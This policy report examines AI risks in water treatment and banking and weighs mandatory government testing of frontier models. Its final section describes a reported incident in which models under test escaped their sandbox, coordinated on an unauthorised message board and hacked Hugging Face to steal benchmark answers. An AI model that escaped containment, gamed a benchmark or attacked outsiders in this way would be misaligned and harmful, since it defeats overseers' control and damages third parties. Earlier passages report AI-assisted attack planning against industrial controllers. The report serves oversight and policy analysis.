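Simpler methods did more harm in the United States. In July 2026, hackers targeted more than 100 water systems that were exposed to the internet, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA (2026) reported that the attackers changed passwords to lock operators out, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Its alert does not mention AI. Some places lost pressure or flooded, but officials reported no evidence that drinking water became unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Greig (2026) wrote in *Cyber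 experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that many of the devices had default passwords or none, and should not have been on the internet.

A few weeks later, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) described unidentified attackers using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring software. The scripts could read and alter a controller's memory. CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also signed the warning. The agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later.

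Two sets of tests suggest how much help models can give. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported on one in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. The security company Frenos ran the other, giving ten models information about industrial targets and asking them to work out the steps of an attack. It carried out nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete plan. Sabin gives these success rates for complete plans:

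| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The best three | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos classed as frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

General ability therefore seems a poor guide to this skill, so testers would have to measure it directly. But the models only had to produce plans, and carrying one out against real equipment is harder. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. It also sells security testing to industrial companies, which gives it a commercial interest in alarming results. On the other hand, its researchers used fairly simple software to guide the models, so better tools might have raised the scores.

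If a developer learned before release that its closed model scored 90%, it could strengthen the safeguards or watch for suspicious accounts. But no test of AI models would have protected a waterworks whose controller was connected to the internet without a password. Disconnecting the controllers would have been cheaper and more effective for the July victims.

### What operators already use

Infrastructure companies have used statistical models for many years. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by CISA with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, describes where they use newer kinds of AI. Small predictive models typically run close to the machinery, where they check for unusual sensor readings or predict when a generator will need repair. Language models typically run on the office network and may use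 data exported from the plant.

Articles such as Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* describe adoption as under way, but reliable public figures are scarce. A utility may acquire AI unintentionally, because some suppliers now build it into their equipment. CISA advises operators to negotiate contracts that disclose such features and let them switch the features off. It also wants suppliers to warn customers if they find that the AI can give bad advice.

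### A waterworks adds an adviser

A hypothetical waterworks treats 400,000 litres of river water an hour and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre, or 800 grams an hour. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can make people ill. The existing controller adds chlorine in proportion to the measured flow, as modern plants commonly do, according to the BESA Center's *Iranian Cyber Sabotage Is Targeting US Water Systems*.

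The manager first installs a model as an adviser. Every hour it reads the sensor data and recommends a dose, and an operator decides whether to use it. The plant sends the data out through a one-way connection, as CISA advises, so nobody can use the model as a route into the controls.

Engineers can test the model's accuracy on several years of the plant's records. These should cover storms, when muddy water uses up more chlorine, and days when a sensor froze or failed. The model should also detect when conditions are unlike anything in its training data and alert the operator to take over.

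The operators need testing too. At one recommendation an hour, the model makes 8,760 a year. If 1 in 200 is wrong, that is about 44 bad recommendations. Operators who catch 90% of them will let about four reach the pump, but if they come to trust the model and catch only half, 22 will. The manager can measure how many the operators catch by inserting wrong recommendations into a training simulator, and should repeat the exercise after a year, when the staff have got used to the model.

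An attacker might also falsify the data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iranian hackers had altered controllers so that a process could become unsafe without alerting anyone. "Operators see normal displays," said Kurt Gaudette of Dragos. An AI adviser given the same false readings would probably report normal operation, and the operator might take this as independent confirmation. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. In the waterworks, that means testing a water sample by hand. Drills should include a scenario in which both the display and the AI model are wrong.

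### The adviser becomes a controller

A year later the manager wants the model to set the pump itself, once a minute. The model now needs a connection back into the control network, so the plant loses the protection of the one-way link. The model's errors also affect the water before anyone has checked the setting.

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. No federal rule requires managers to follow this advice, but a manager who did would keep the language model as an adviser, use a small predictive model for dosing and have an operator approve unusual changes.

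CISA also recommends testing in stages. The waterworks could begin with a simulated plant, where one check is whether the model allows for delays. If the chlorine sensor is 20 minutes downstream of the pump, a model that raises the dose every minute while the reading is low will have raised it 20 times before the sensor detects the first increase. Engineers would then connect the real controller to the simulation, cut the link to the model, freeze a sensor and feed in impossible readings. After each fault, the plant should return to the old flow formula without a jump in the dose.

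The next step is a trial at the live plant, in which the old controller still runs the pump while engineers record what the model would have done. At one setting per minute, a month produces 43,200 settings. If all of them are acceptable, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 14,400, which would still allow about 36 bad settings a year. This limit is too optimistic, because conditions change little from one minute to the next and a dry month doesn't test how the model handles floods.

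When the model takes over, ordinary software could keep its dose within 10% of the flow formula's 2 milligrams per litre, so between 1.8 and 2.2. This makes most errors harmless. But if a storm raises the required dose to 3 milligrams, the limit prevents the model from supplying it, and an operator has to step in. Staff therefore have to keep practising manual control, which many American waterworks suddenly needed in July.

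### What a hardware limit catches

Suppose that the dosing pump physically cannot deliver more than 1,600 grams of chlorine an hour, twice the normal amount. No software fault or intruder on the network can raise that limit. The protection is only partial, though, because the flow falls to 100,000 litres an hour at night, and the same amount of chlorine is then more concentrated.

| Fault | Chlorine added per litre | Does the pump's limit help? |
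|---|---|---|
| Model orders ten times the normal dose by day | 4 mg instead of 20 mg | Yes |
| Model orders ten times the normal dose at night | 16 mg instead of 20 mg | Barely |
| Flow meter reads double by day, and the model believes it | 4 mg instead of 2 mg | No |
| Model stops the pump | None | No |

A separate chlorine sensor that stops the pump at a high reading and sounds an alarm at a low one would catch most of these faults. It must not send its readings through the controller it checks, or an attacker could falsify both. But when the pump stops, the plant has to stop supplying water or switch to a backup.

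Safety devices differ in how well they resist an attacker. The Siemens equipment in the NSA advisory includes programmable safety controllers, and an attacker who gets into one might be able to raise its limits. A pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose does not have this weakness.

### Who can require what

Most of what the federal government has written about AI in infrastructure is advice. The binding rules mostly concern cybersecurity or the quality of the final product.

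| Document or rule | Who it covers | Binding? | What it means for an installed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2025 guidance | Any infrastructure operator | No | Test in stages, keep people involved and have a fallback |
| NIST's planned profile | Any infrastructure operator | No | To be developed |
| Grid security standards | Companies that run large power stations and the high-voltage grid | Yes | Keep it secure and control changes |
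| Safe Drinking Water Act, Section 1433 | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Yes | Include it in a risk assessment and emergency plan |
| Drinking-water limits | Public water systems | Yes | The water must meet the limits, whatever sets the dose |

NIST announced its profile in April 2026. Sheh and Stanley (2026) wrote in *Concept Note* that it would help operators choose ways to manage risk and explain their requirements to suppliers. It is meant to cover predictable behaviour, safe failure and rigorous testing. The profile is not binding, but a utility could hold a supplier to such requirements by writing them into a contract.

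Electricity has the firmest rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes standards that become compulsory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. At the most important control centres, companies must test many software changes before making them. These tests are mainly meant to confirm that the security controls still work, so a company could comply while using a model that gives bad advice. The standards also require certified human operators in the main control rooms, so a company could not leave a model to run one alone. The standards mostly do not cover the local networks that deliver power to homes, which the states oversee. Nuclear power stations face stricter rules, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a change that noticeably raises the risk of an accident.

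The federal government has much less control over water systems. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary in CyberScoop, notes that the EPA lacks clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity requirements. The agency can act on critical flaws in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA) Cybersecurity Provisions* explains that it can also enforce Section 1433 of that act, which requires larger systems to assess the risks to their computers and automated equipment. This requirement does not apply to systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer. About 45,000 systems, or nine in ten, are that small.

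Many of the larger systems have not complied either. In a 2024 notice cited by the Congressional Research Service (2026), the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems inspected since September 2023 had violated basic requirements of Section 1433. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the EPA tried to extend its existing powers to cybersecurity assessments in March 2023 but withdrew the requirement seven months later after legal challenges.

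The limits on chlorine offer some protection. The yearly average in the pipes may not exceed 4 milligrams per litre, and plants that use river or lake water may not let the level entering the pipes stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. These limits apply whether a person or a model sets the dose. But a violation is found only after the water already has too much or too little chlorine, and the yearly average can stay within the limit even if the level is too high for an afternoon.

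A bill from Senators Klobuchar and Schiff would set tiered cybersecurity standards for water systems and provide $600 million a year. Another bill, supported by the water industry association AWWA, would create an independent body to write minimum requirements under the EPA's oversight, similar to the arrangement for the electric grid. Both bills deal with cybersecurity, so they might not cover an AI model that adds the wrong dose of treatment chemicals without having been hacked. The EU will regulate such a model more directly, because its list of high-risk AI systems includes safety components in the water supply.

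### The proposed test centres

The Great American AI Act, the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have NIST and the Energy Department set up AI security test centres with federal laboratories and private companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centres would evaluate models' abilities and weaknesses and organise a public hacking event. The draft would also authorise $300 million over three years for the Commerce Department's testing centre, about ten times the centre's current annual budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

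Test centres like these would mainly help against attackers. The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory already has a full-scale section of power grid for experiments, so testers there could find out whether a model's attack plan works on real equipment. That would clearly improve on Frenos's test, which stopped at the plan.

The centres could help as much with installed AI if Congress told them to test commercial products for utilities. A town with two water engineers cannot build a simulated plant. But many towns buy similar controllers, so a centre could test a dosing product once on the common ones and publish the faults it found. Each town would then have to check only its own sensors, its connections and whether its staff could take over.

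This would work only if utilities had access to the centres. Warner's bill would explicitly open its NSA test-bed to infrastructure operators and their suppliers, and the House could copy that provision. The House would also have to decide what happens when a model tests badly, because a test centre cannot order a waterworks to disconnect a faulty model, and the EPA probably cannot either, outside an emergency.

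## AI models in banks and financial markets

Banks have had a routine for checking models for longer than utilities have. Under model risk management, a bank lists its models, has them tested by people who did not build them, approves each one for a stated purpose and keeps monitoring it. American supervisors had guidance on credit-scoring models by 1997 and on model validation in general by 2000. But in April 2026 they left generative AI out of their main guidance, so fewer formal expectations may now apply to a language model that helps decide on loans than to the simple formula it replaces.

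### From the 2011 guidance to the 2026 guidance

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, set the standard for 15 years. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It asked banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Staff with no stake in the outcome would then validate each model, which involved three kinds of work:

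- checking its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions make sense;
- comparing its predictions with what happened, including in a period that its developers had not used to build it;
- monitoring whether it still worked as customers, products and markets changed.

Banks were to review each model at least once a year and hold suppliers' models to the same standard. For most models, the bank itself decided whether to use them.

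SR 11-7 was guidance, although separate bank capital rules required validation. In practice, banks had little choice but to follow it, because examiners could criticise a bank that neglected it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office considered it effectively a rule.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

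| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least yearly | As often as the risk warrants |
| Who validates | Generally staff independent of the model's development and use | Rigour matters more than where the validators sit in the organisation |
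| Generative AI | Not mentioned, but covered if it produced a quantitative estimate | Excluded, along with AI agents |
| Result of ignoring it | Possible criticism from examiners | No criticism for that alone |

Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. Older kinds of machine learning remain covered, but the agencies excluded generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". That reason has some merit, since a yearly review is poorly suited to a model that changes every few weeks. But the exclusion applies to every use of generative AI, including lending as well as drafting emails. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced that the agencies would soon request information about banks' use of AI.

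The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which covers generative AI and agents in lending, payments and trading. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. Examiners are to consider the consequences of a failure more than how advanced the technology is, so a simple agent that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no requirements for banks.

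Tolomia (2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI, including its use in lending, in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. In September, an association of state supervisors published AI questions and risk tiers for state examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many that are too small for SR 26-2 to be very relevant.

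### A loan model from an outside supplier

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets lends to small businesses using a formula with 50 parameters. It wants to replace the formula with a developer's general-purpose model, which would estimate each applicant's chance of default from their accounts and business plan. The bank would use the model through an interface, and the developer would keep the weights. The bank decides to follow the old validation steps anyway.

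| Step | Can the bank do it alone? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose and list the model | Yes | Nothing |
| Compare the model with the old formula | Yes | Nothing |
| Test for bias with paired applications | Yes | Nothing |
| Test predictions on past loans | Partly | Knowledge of what the training data contained |
| Check the design and data | Hardly at all | Training data, weights and design documents |
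| Monitor the model in use | Partly | Notice of updates |

A test on past loans can overstate how well the new model predicts defaults. Suppose the bank takes 10,000 loans from 2023, of which 300 defaulted, and has the formula and the new model each pick out the riskiest 2,000. The formula's list contains 140 of the defaults and the new model's list contains 180. If the new model's training data runs to 2025, it may include news stories or court notices about some of the businesses that failed. Some of its correct picks could then come from information about the defaults themselves, which would not be available for a new applicant.

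SR 11-7 called for testing models on data from a period that the developers had not used. A bank without access to the training data cannot be sure which period that is. It can remove names and addresses from the loan applications used in the test, but a distinctive business might still be recognisable. A more reliable test uses only loans made after the training data ends. The bank would then have to wait at least a year to see who defaulted, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

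American law requires a lender to give a rejected applicant specific reasons. A language model can write reasons, but they may not be what drove its estimate. To test a reason such as high debts, bank staff can halve the debts in a copy of the application and run it again. If the estimate barely changes, the bank shouldn't give the applicant that reason.

An unannounced update to the model could undo all this work. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans a month, of which about 30 normally default within a year, and an update makes the model worse, raising that number to 40. The bank would not see the full increase until about a year later. Even then, it couldn't be sure the update had caused the increase, because chance alone would produce 40 or more defaults in about 4% of months.

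A bank can check the model much faster by running the same 2,000 test applications through it every night. If random variation normally changes about 20 decisions and 120 change one night, somebody has probably altered the model. The bank can then return to the old formula while it investigates. This check costs little and the bank can run it without the developer's help, but it does not show whether the new decisions are better or worse.

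An open-weight model would solve the update problem, since the bank could keep one version for as long as it liked. The bank would still know little about the training data, and many of the best open models are Chinese. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that American regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology.

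The bank would do better to use the general-purpose model only to extract figures such as revenue and existing debt from the applicant's documents, and still estimate the risk with the formula. Staff can check an extracted figure against the document in a minute, whereas they need a year to check a prediction of default. The bank would lose whatever the model might have learned from the business plan, but it could validate the system that makes the decision.

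The OCC has been more open to a larger role for generative AI in banks. In a May report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), it expected that banks might use the technology more for "material financial decisions". The report also listed poor explainability, data poisoning and unsettled validation methods among the difficulties.

### When many firms rely on the same models

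A bank can test its own model thoroughly and still miss a risk that arises because other banks use the same one. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are unrelated, a creditworthy person who applies to all three has a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05³) of being refused by all of them. If they use the same model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 20. Out of a million such applicants, all three lenders would refuse about 125 in the first case and 50,000 in the second. Each lender would measure the same 5% error rate in both cases.

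The same arithmetic applies to bad loans. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance in a given year of a model error large enough to threaten them. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that at least five banks get into trouble in the same year is about 1 in 40 million, compared with 1 in 100 if they all share one model. Real banks would fall somewhere in between, because they use different data, instructions and cut-offs.

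Buying models from different developers may do less to prevent shared errors than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study used exam questions and a job-applicant screening task, so the rate of agreement on loan decisions could be quite different.

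A shared supplier can also stop working. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted several British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax. A government can also cause an outage. During the export restriction of June 2026, a bank that had built its fraud checks on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for more than two weeks.

The best recent figures on financial firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers come from a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying the Financial Times, gives the results. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of the reported relationships for cloud services and computing power. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of these outside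 systems, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported.

In the previous survey, from 2024, the three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers but 44% of model providers, according to the CMS's *BoE/FCA* summary. Banks that choose different models may therefore still depend on the same data centres.

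Herding, in which traders copy one another or react the same way to a signal, is a less immediate problem. About 80% of the firms in the 2026 survey used AI agents, but only 2% gave them much autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

Simulations disagree about how AI models would behave when trading. In one from the Wharton business school, described by 凤凰网, trading programs that never communicated gradually learned to respond to one another in ways that manipulated prices. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models repeat a laboratory experiment on herding, in which each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what others have traded, and then decides whether to buy or sell.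 The models relied on their own clue more than human participants had, so they herded less. But the researchers could make them herd by guiding them to maximise profit. Neither experiment resembles a real market closely enough to predict a crash, but together they suggest that a trading model's instructions may matter as much as the choice of model.

### How supervisors' answers differ

CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes national approaches as increasingly divergent. The main difference is whether officials have authority over the model's supplier as well as the bank.

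| | Main instrument | Does it cover generative AI? | Can officials supervise the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework | Only the framework does | They can examine some companies that serve banks |
| United Kingdom | Principles on model risk and rules on resilience | Yes | Yes, after the Treasury designates it as critical |
| European Union | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Yes, when a supplier provides it as a digital service | Yes, after EU authorities designate it as critical |
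| Singapore | Guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Yes | Mostly through the bank |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and send it to the authorities. The authorities can then see how many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single bank could work out. EU authorities used the registers to choose the first 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. These included the large cloud companies, but no company whose main business is developing frontier models. A critical supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

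DORA also requires contracts for important services to include rights of inspection and a plan for leaving the supplier. It is weaker on the problem in the loan example, because suppliers must give notice of developments that could materially affect the agreed level of service, but an update could change who gets a loan without disrupting the service. The most important firms must undergo realistic attack tests at least every three years, which is infrequent given that AI models' hacking ability can change within months.

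Singapore's proposal is the closest to the earlier American approach. Its central bank wants financial firms to list their uses of AI, including generative AI and agents, rate how important each use is, and test and monitor it accordingly. Such guidelines are not law, but the central bank considers compliance when it assesses a firm's risk. In April, the United States gave up much of its own pressure on firms to follow such guidelines.

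In Britain the argument has been about how quickly the authorities are acting. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused them of a "wait and see" approach. It wanted AI-specific stress tests and complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any critical suppliers. The Bank of England's deputy governor rejected the charge in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). By July the Bank was exploring ways to shut down AI trading in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

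In November the Bank agreed to part of what the committee had wanted. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the Bank's 2027 test of operational resilience will include a frontier AI scenario. The exercise will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services. This approach suits a cyberattack or a shared outage, but it would probably reveal less about correlated errors in lending, which can build up for years while computer systems work normally.

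### Banks and the models that find software flaws

Frontier AI can harm even banks that don't use it, because attackers can use it to find vulnerabilities in their software. In the British survey, 88% of firms expected frontier models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as an increasingly prominent threat to financial stability.

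The security company CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to Anand and colleagues. An executive at a large European bank told them that AI could do major damage to banks and markets within six months.

Supervisors have responded in two main ways, one of which is sharing what defenders know. In July the Bank of England set up a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the UK Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. The American counterpart is the US Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, created by Executive Order 14409. The order does not require the US Treasury to test how well models perform banking tasks.

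The other response is to assume that some attacks will succeed. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to Anand and colleagues' sources. British authorities planned a December exercise on coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once, and are updating the attack tests they run on individual firms. Recovery plans are useful whichever model an attacker has, including an open-weight model that no government tested before release.

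American supervisors are asking similar questions but have less leverage. The agencies recently raised the threshold for formally criticising a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants them to reverse the change because it could hinder oversight of AI risks. State attorneys general have separately asked Congress to bring AI agents under closer supervision, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

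### A government test as a seal of approval

PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggested that banks could soon see the government's voluntary cyber review almost as "a seal of inspection". This is a plausible prediction of how banks will behave, because most firms in the British survey already relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, and suppliers can offer a better assurance if they can mention a government review.

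But the review cannot support that use. A model qualifies for it if it is dangerously good at hacking, which doesn't show whether it predicts defaults, treats applicants fairly or gives true reasons for a refusal. The benchmark is also classified, so the bank couldn't find out how the model performed. Even SR 26-2, which is lenient, describes validating a supplier's product as an important part of managing model risk.

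Government tests could save banks some work if officials published the results. A good candidate is a test of how often an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email, because the answer matters to every bank and few small banks could measure it well. The results would apply only to the model version tested, and each bank would still have to try the model on its own loans and customers.

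Before the 2008 crisis, many investors relied on credit ratings instead of examining mortgage securities themselves, and regulators had written ratings into their rules. The rating agencies misjudged the same kinds of mortgages, and investors around the world took losses at the same time. In 2010 Congress ordered federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. A seal of approval for AI models could recreate the problem by steering every bank towards the same few products and giving them all a reason not to examine those products further.

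## The arguments for and against a national-security mandate

A mandate would require developers to let government-approved testers examine their most capable models. Supporters in Congress mostly justify it on national-security grounds. Since the summer of 2026, their main evidence has been an attack that OpenAI's models carried out during one of the company's tests. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders in September that such incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger, Solender reported. But the attack is much stronger evidence for some kinds of mandate than for others.

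### The July 2026 intrusions

In July OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access and could only download software packages through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, moved into OpenAI's wider research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the benchmark's answers. They broke into its servers using stolen login details and more unknown flaws, and took the answers from a live database.

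About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cited a review by the research institute METR. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but did not know whose model was responsible when it announced the break-in (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI said that one of its models had caused it.

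A compulsory test before release would probably not have prevented this. It would not have applied to the prototype, which OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already with selected customers, in what Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* described as a limited preview. Stronger safeguards in the customer version would have made no difference, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced safeguards for the test.

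Testing the models' conduct before internal use might have given a warning. In simulated scenarios that AISI later ran, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack an unrelated outsider in 7% of runs. At that rate, 100 independent runs would have a 99.9% chance of revealing at least one attempt. But somebody would still have had to act on the result. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

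The most useful rule would have covered how developers contain and monitor models during tests. An inspector who didn't know about the flaw in the intermediary program could still reasonably have approved the test environment. Live monitoring would have been more likely to catch the attack, because it went on for days.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not require a company to report a repeat of this attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill's reporting duty exempts red-teaming and other structured testing. The sponsors cited the attack when they introduced the bill, but their draft was dated 13 July, before the attack became public.

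Release tests would matter more if a company planned to sell a model like the prototype. Thousands of customers could then give it difficult goals on their own networks, and most of these customers would have far fewer security staff than OpenAI.

### The case for compulsion

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no chance to refuse the risk. A hospital that lost power because someone had used a model to attack the grid would be in the same position. Customers can negotiate protection for themselves but have little reason to pay to protect outsiders, so developers will tend to test too little.

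Opponents can reply that the fear of lawsuits from injured outsiders makes developers careful without any official approving their products. But lawsuits are a weak deterrent when the damage exceeds what a developer can pay. Suppose a developer has $20 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. Society's expected loss is $500 million, but the developer's is only $20 million. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $250 million and the developer's by $10 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

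The richest companies could pay for much larger disasters. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, although much of that value would disappear after a catastrophe. Smaller developers are therefore the least able to pay, and most of the bills treat them more lightly. Victims also have to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face at first did not know.

Another argument for a mandate is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else and can choose what to reveal. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the July attack but limited the review to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review still had value, as it produced 91 pages, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own report. But a government with legal powers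 could also have asked about events in June.

Disclosure duties and audits could correct much of this imbalance without giving officials a veto over releases. They would probably be enough for a bank choosing between two models, but they would do less about a model that helps attackers from the day it goes on sale, because attackers would already have it by the time defenders read the report.

Some tests also require secret knowledge. An evaluator who asks a model about nuclear weapon design has to know whether the answer is right, and most private testers may not know. This is a good reason to have government testers but a weaker reason to make testing mandatory, since agencies already run classified tests on models that developers volunteer. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's standards.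 These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money.

Developers can also withdraw voluntary access, and would be most tempted to when a test threatened an important launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations told senators that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Opponents can point out that the leading American companies have kept cooperating, and that a law might lead them to share only what their lawyers said it required. But much of this cooperation depends on officials' informal leverage, which may change with the administration.

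The last argument is that competition discourages testing. Suppose two developers could each spend another month testing, which would save each of them $100 million in later accidents and lawsuits. If both wait, each loses $50 million in sales, so both come out ahead. A developer that waits alone loses $300 million in sales, most of it to its rival, so neither can safely wait alone. Each would be tempted to break an informal promise to wait, but a law that binds both removes that temptation.

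The September accord is meant to solve this problem without a law. It commits the companies to controls and audits but doesn't require them to wait for each other. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reported, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". An American law wouldn't solve the problem between countries either, since a Chinese developer could use the extra month to catch up.

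### Delay and the race with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to Solender. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but China already requires official checks before companies launch many public AI services.

The burden of a compulsory wait depends on how often developers release models. Senator Warner's September bill would give the government 45 days with a model before release. The table applies a 45-day wait to OpenAI's main releases over almost a year, assuming each model was otherwise ready on the day it came out.

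| Model | Actual release | Days since previous release | Release after a 45-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | 21 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | 27 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | 25 January 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 22 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 19 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 7 June 2026 |
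| GPT-5.6 (limited preview) | 26 June 2026 | 64 | 10 August 2026 |

The average interval between releases was 54 days. Had the wait applied, customers would have been without OpenAI's newest finished model on 237 of the 323 days between the first release and the last. GPT-5.1 would have gone on sale 16 days after its successor was ready. The pace has not slowed much since. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* puts GPT-6 Astra nearly two months after the general release of GPT-5.6.

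But the delays would not accumulate if OpenAI could work on the next model while officials tested the last one. Each release would come 45 days late, but the number of releases would stay the same. A 45-day delay is less than a fifth of the eight-month lead that CAISI measured over DeepSeek V4 Pro, but more than a third of the roughly four-month lead in cyber ability over GLM-5.2.

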